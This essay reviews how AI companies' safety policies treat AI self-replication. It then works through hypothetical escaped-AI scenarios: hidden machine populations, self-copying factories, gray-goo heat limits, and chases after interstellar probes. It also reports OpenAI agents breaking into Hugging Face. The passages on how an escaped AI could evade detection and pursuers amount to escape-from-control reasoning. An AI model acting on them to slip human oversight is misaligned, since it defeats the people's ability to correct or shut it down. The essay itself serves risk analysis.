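Replication was once among the main warning signs in companies' safety policies. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, required a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, for a model that could do various things leading up to autonomous replication. The October 2024 version replaced that rule with a "checkpoint", which a model would reach if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger protections, but would not trigger them automatically.

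Anthropic explained that it had adopted the original rule so that some threshold would be in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication at the level it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3. In a response in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a reader fairly complained that the checkpoint in the 2024 text did not commit the company to any particular action. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed to publish an update, start testing for automated AI research, and aim to be close to ASL-3 security by the time a model reached the checkpoint. The policy kept replication only as an example of what might lie beyond the checkpoint.

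OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split an older category, model autonomy, into three. It kept AI self-improvement among the risks that require safeguards at set thresholds, and moved replication and long-range autonomy to a list for further research. To return to the main list, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it did not yet understand well enough how replication would cause harm.

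OpenAI also defined replication narrowly. To count, the AI has to cause severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) without using abilities covered by another main category, such as cybersecurity. An AI that spread by breaking into computers would therefore count mainly as a cybersecurity risk. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it also means that OpenAI does not have to check whether moderate skills at hacking, earning money and hiding could together produce an AI that people cannot remove. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is bound to fail.

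Ngo says the field took an early interest in replication because researchers had introduced it as a benchmark, something easy to measure that roughly tracked other dangers. He reported that Christiano regretted how much people had come to treat it as a threat in its own right. By late 2025, METR, which began as part of a research centre that Christiano founded, had moved on and listed its priorities as the risk of losing control across the whole industry, the automation of AI research along with other autonomous abilities, and the monitoring of AI behaviour.

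The events of 2026 did not clearly reverse this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a governance research centre's analysis of Anthropic's rewritten policy, describes thresholds for high-stakes sabotage and automated research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, three days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it was not a response to that attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not make replication a threshold, but it covers the result of an escape by counting the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" as loss of control.

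The Hugging Face attack fits Ngo's argument better than Segerie's. The agents ran on OpenAI's chips, with access that OpenAI had given them or failed to protect, and they did not need to copy themselves to do damage. OpenAI had warned 15 months earlier that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get around its sandboxes and monitoring.

But some of the reasons for lowering the priority have weakened. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, well past Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. Replication is also easier to measure than it was when OpenAI moved it to the research list, because Palisade and Anthropic have since tested it from start to finish. OpenAI's main reason still has some force, because nobody has yet shown how escaped copies would go from spreading to causing severe harm while staying behind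 the companies' own models.

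## When the system can also build its own hardware

An escaped AI can copy its software but not the machines that run it. It depends on people to make its chips, generate its electricity and replace failed parts. This dependence is probably the pursuers' strongest advantage, because it works even against copies they never find. Suppose a hidden population has 100,000 machines and 10 per cent of them fail each year. Without replacements, about 59,000 are left after five years and 35,000 after ten. To keep its numbers steady, the AI has to buy or steal about 10,000 machines a year, and somebody may notice each purchase or theft. Its dependence also gives it a reason not to wreck the economy that supplies it.

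Closing its accounts, securing other people's servers or cutting off grid power would no longer stop an AI that could make and power its own machines. The number of copies it could sustain would rise with every factory it built. This is all hypothetical, since no AI has built a chip factory and nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which someone orders a very capable AI to hide, set up factories that copy themselves, and improve until it can take over. If ordinary factories are too easy to find, the AI builds them underground or far from Earth. The post explains little about how the AI would get that far, beyond noting that robotics is improving rapidly.

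### What a factory needs to copy itself

In 1980, the engineer Robert Freitas designed a space probe that would build copies of itself. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes its payload as a 450-tonne robotic factory with mining excavators, chemical processors, assembly robots and repair machines. Each copy would have taken 500 years, mostly because the probe gathered fuel slowly.

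Ellery's group has since 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print simple neural-network circuits. The word "imminent" still seems premature, since an electric motor is far easier to make than a data-centre chip. A factory that could make 99 per cent of a 500-tonne copy of itself would still need five tonnes of parts from elsewhere. If those parts included the chips, pursuers could halt its growth by controlling chip sales, unless the AI had stockpiled enough. They would keep this advantage until the AI could make the hardest parts too.

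### Growth that gives off heat

Building machines takes energy, and nearly all of it ends up as heat that somebody might detect. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) worked out what this would mean for microscopic robots that turned living matter into copies of themselves, a scenario known as "gray goo". Nobody has built such robots. Ellery recounts one objection, that a tool made of atoms is too big and sticky to place other atoms precisely.

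Freitas estimated that the smallest workable robot could copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the process, the descendants of one robot could consume the world's living matter in about two hours. But making a kilogram of robots would release about 100 megajoules of heat. A population of mass M that copies itself every τ seconds therefore gives off heat at a rate of roughly

P = (100 MJ/kg) × M/τ

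For a given mass, robots that copy themselves twice as fast give off twice as much heat. At 100 seconds per copy, 50 million tonnes of robots, or 0.001 per cent of the mass of all living things, would raise the Earth's average surface temperature to 27°C. To keep the temperature from rising further, the robots would have to slow down, and their last 17 doublings would take about seven months instead of half an hour. Otherwise, they would eventually boil the water and burn the plants they needed as raw material.

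Robots trying to stay hidden would have to go slower still. Freitas calculated that they would need about 20 months if they warmed the Earth by only 4°C, which he considered roughly the threshold for immediate detection. A population slow enough to stay below that threshold would need many years, and people could find it by sampling soil and water.

The argument depends on the robots wasting a lot of energy. If they released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the final doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the water. That efficiency may be theoretically possible, but Freitas knew of no design that achieved it.

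Detecting faster-growing robots at a smaller total mass also does not give the pursuers more time. Freitas considered robots on the sea floor that fed on methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, and estimated that existing instruments could detect them once they gave off two terawatts. Robots that copy themselves every 1,000 seconds would reach that level at 20,000 tonnes, and those that do so every 100 seconds would reach it at 2,000 tonnes. If nothing then slowed them, the slower robots would use up the ocean's carbon about nine hours after detection, and the faster ones after about one hour. Early detection therefore helps only if heat or a shortage of materials slows the growth, or if defenders are ready to act at once.

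Airborne robots powered by sunlight would be especially hard to stop in time. Freitas calculated that they could block out the Sun in two days, not counting the time they would need to spread around the world. Instruments would detect them when they blocked 1 per cent of the light, only about 3.5 hours before the sky went dark. He hoped better dust monitors could detect a population a hundred-millionth of the final size, which would extend the warning to about 14 hours.

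As a defence, Freitas proposed storing robots with fine nets at a million sites, ready to sweep the air. One sweep would take about 24 hours, so the sky would go dark before it finished. With 10,000 times as much netting, a sweep might take 15 minutes. He expected the defenders to catch up even with the slower sweep, because the replicating robots could no longer multiply exponentially once they shaded one another.

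He also thought defenders would have the advantage while the hostile robots were still multiplying. Defenders can stockpile equipment beforehand, they don't have to copy themselves while they fight, and destroying a machine usually takes less effort than building one. If destroying a robot takes 10 seconds and copying one takes 100, defenders can hold the population steady with a tenth of its mass. Once the robots stop multiplying and begin to attack, the stockpile is the only one of these advantages that remains fully effective. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) accepts that effective countermeasures would take significant effort to develop.

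For an AI that built ordinary factories, heat would be a weaker clue at first. A factory using 100 megawatts would add about 0.001 per cent to the roughly ten terawatts that people generate, and it would look like any other industrial plant. An underground factory would stand out more, because it would have to release as much heat as the ground naturally gives off over 2,000 square kilometres. Freitas recommended that satellites watch the Earth continuously for new hot spots. That would help pursuers find a factory in an unexpected place, but not one that appeared to belong to a legitimate company.

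### A race to build in space

In online debates about AI risk, some people argue that an AI could never be caught if it began copying its machines in space before anyone else. An AI working for people would have the same advantage if it started first.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, set out to show that expansion on this scale is physically possible. They considered only technology compatible with known physics that they thought people might develop over the next few thousand years. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and turn it into more solar collectors, which power more mining. After 31 years, Mercury is gone and the collectors surround the Sun. Launching probes towards every reachable galaxy would then take about six hours of the Sun's output or less.

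The collectors have to double about 55 times, or once every seven months on average, to grow from one square kilometre to a full shell around the Sun. A rival that started five years later and grew at the same pace would have only about 1/450 as much equipment. If both were competing for the same planet, the earlier one might effectively have won before either launched a probe. But these figures assume full automation and machines that can copy themselves, which Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge are beyond present human ability.

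### How long a chase would take

Suppose the escaped AI's probes leave the Solar System at speed v and pursuers follow at speed w after a head start of T years. When the pursuers leave, the probes are already vT away. After another t years, the probes have travelled v(T + t) and the pursuers wt. Setting the distances equal gives

t = vT/(w − v)

If the probes travel at 0.5 times the speed of light, the pursuers travel at 0.6, and the probes have a ten-year head start, the chase takes 50 years. If the two speeds are nearly the same, the gap closes very slowly, and if they are equal, it never closes. Nothing can travel faster than light, so probes that travel close to that speed are almost impossible to catch.

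Catching one probe would not end the pursuit, because others could have gone in every direction. Doubling the search radius multiplies the volume to search by eight. The table assumes a ten-year head start and uses Ellery's figure of 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun. Speeds are given as fractions of the speed of light.

| Probe speed | Pursuer speed | Years to catch up | Distance in light years | Stars within that distance |
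|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (a light beam) | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 500 | 255 | 280,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 (a light beam) | 990 | 990 | 16 million |

Over much longer distances, some probes could get away permanently, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a group fleeing fast enough towards one of these galaxies could be impossible to catch by the time anyone worked out which way it had gone.

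### What could slow the probes down

The formula assumes that the probes never stop, but a probe has to stop to build copies. Suppose the AI's probes travel at half the speed of light and stop for ten years every ten light years to build more. Their average speed falls to a third of the speed of light. Pursuers flying nonstop at the same top speed would catch the leading probes after 20 years, but would never catch probes that kept moving.

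Braking also takes a lot of fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a probe carrying a 30-gram payload would need to weigh about 35 tonnes at launch to slow down from half the speed of light with a nuclear fission rocket. A pursuer designed only to smash into its target would not need that fuel. But the probes they describe fly directly to distant targets and need only two or three stages to reach every star, so pursuers would have few chances to gain on them.

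Limited resources would also slow the population's growth. The number of factories around one star can double only until they run short of material or energy. After that, growth depends on reaching new stars, and since no probe can exceed the speed of light, the volume within reach grows no faster than the cube of time. The leading probes would probably leave plenty of material behind, which pursuers could use to build machines.

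The probes might also wear out or make faulty copies. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that manufacturing errors would build up over generations until the probes stopped working, so each civilisation's probes would fill only a small sphere. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can keep the design accurate over the 24 or so generations needed to fill the Galaxy. Such codes work well for stored data such as an AI's weights, but the argument is less convincing for worn tools and impure materials, which a probe would have to detect and correct physically.

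*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) adds that hazards could limit the spread of probes much as they limit that of species. But *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that the probes would keep spreading as long as they replicated faster than they failed.

### Hunting probes, or getting there first

Scientists discussed how to deal with self-copying probes long before the current debate about AI. In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that such probes could fill the Galaxy in about 300 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Since none have been found here, he concluded that no other technological civilisation exists.

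The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in 1983. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) recounts their calculation that a single probe, if its copies multiplied without limit, could turn the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of itself within two million years. They argued that any civilisation able to build such probes would see the danger and decide not to build them. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) reports that they also suggested some civilisations had built machines to prey on the probes.

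In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) explains that Tipler saw copying errors as a possible danger but thought engineers could build limits on reproduction into the probes. That would be little help against an escaped AI, because the AI would design the probes itself. It might still choose to limit them for its own safety. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) predicts that a strategic AI would see uncontrolled copying as a major risk and expand slowly and quietly. That would give pursuers more time but fewer signs to follow.

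Hunting machines would face the same problem as in the chase formula. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) points out that predators would struggle to catch prey with the same top speed. Even hunters that can catch their prey might not eliminate them all. In a simulation that Ellery describes, the numbers of predators and prey rose and fell before stabilizing with many prey still alive.

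Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation worried about escapes could send "police probes" everywhere first, with orders to prevent unauthorised building. These probes would already be in place, so they would not have to catch up with an escaped AI. But they would need to copy themselves to cover so much space, and their makers would have to be sure of controlling them for millions of years. Stopping the AI before it left Earth would be far easier, because its first machines would have to travel on rockets that people build and launch, and people could inspect the cargo.
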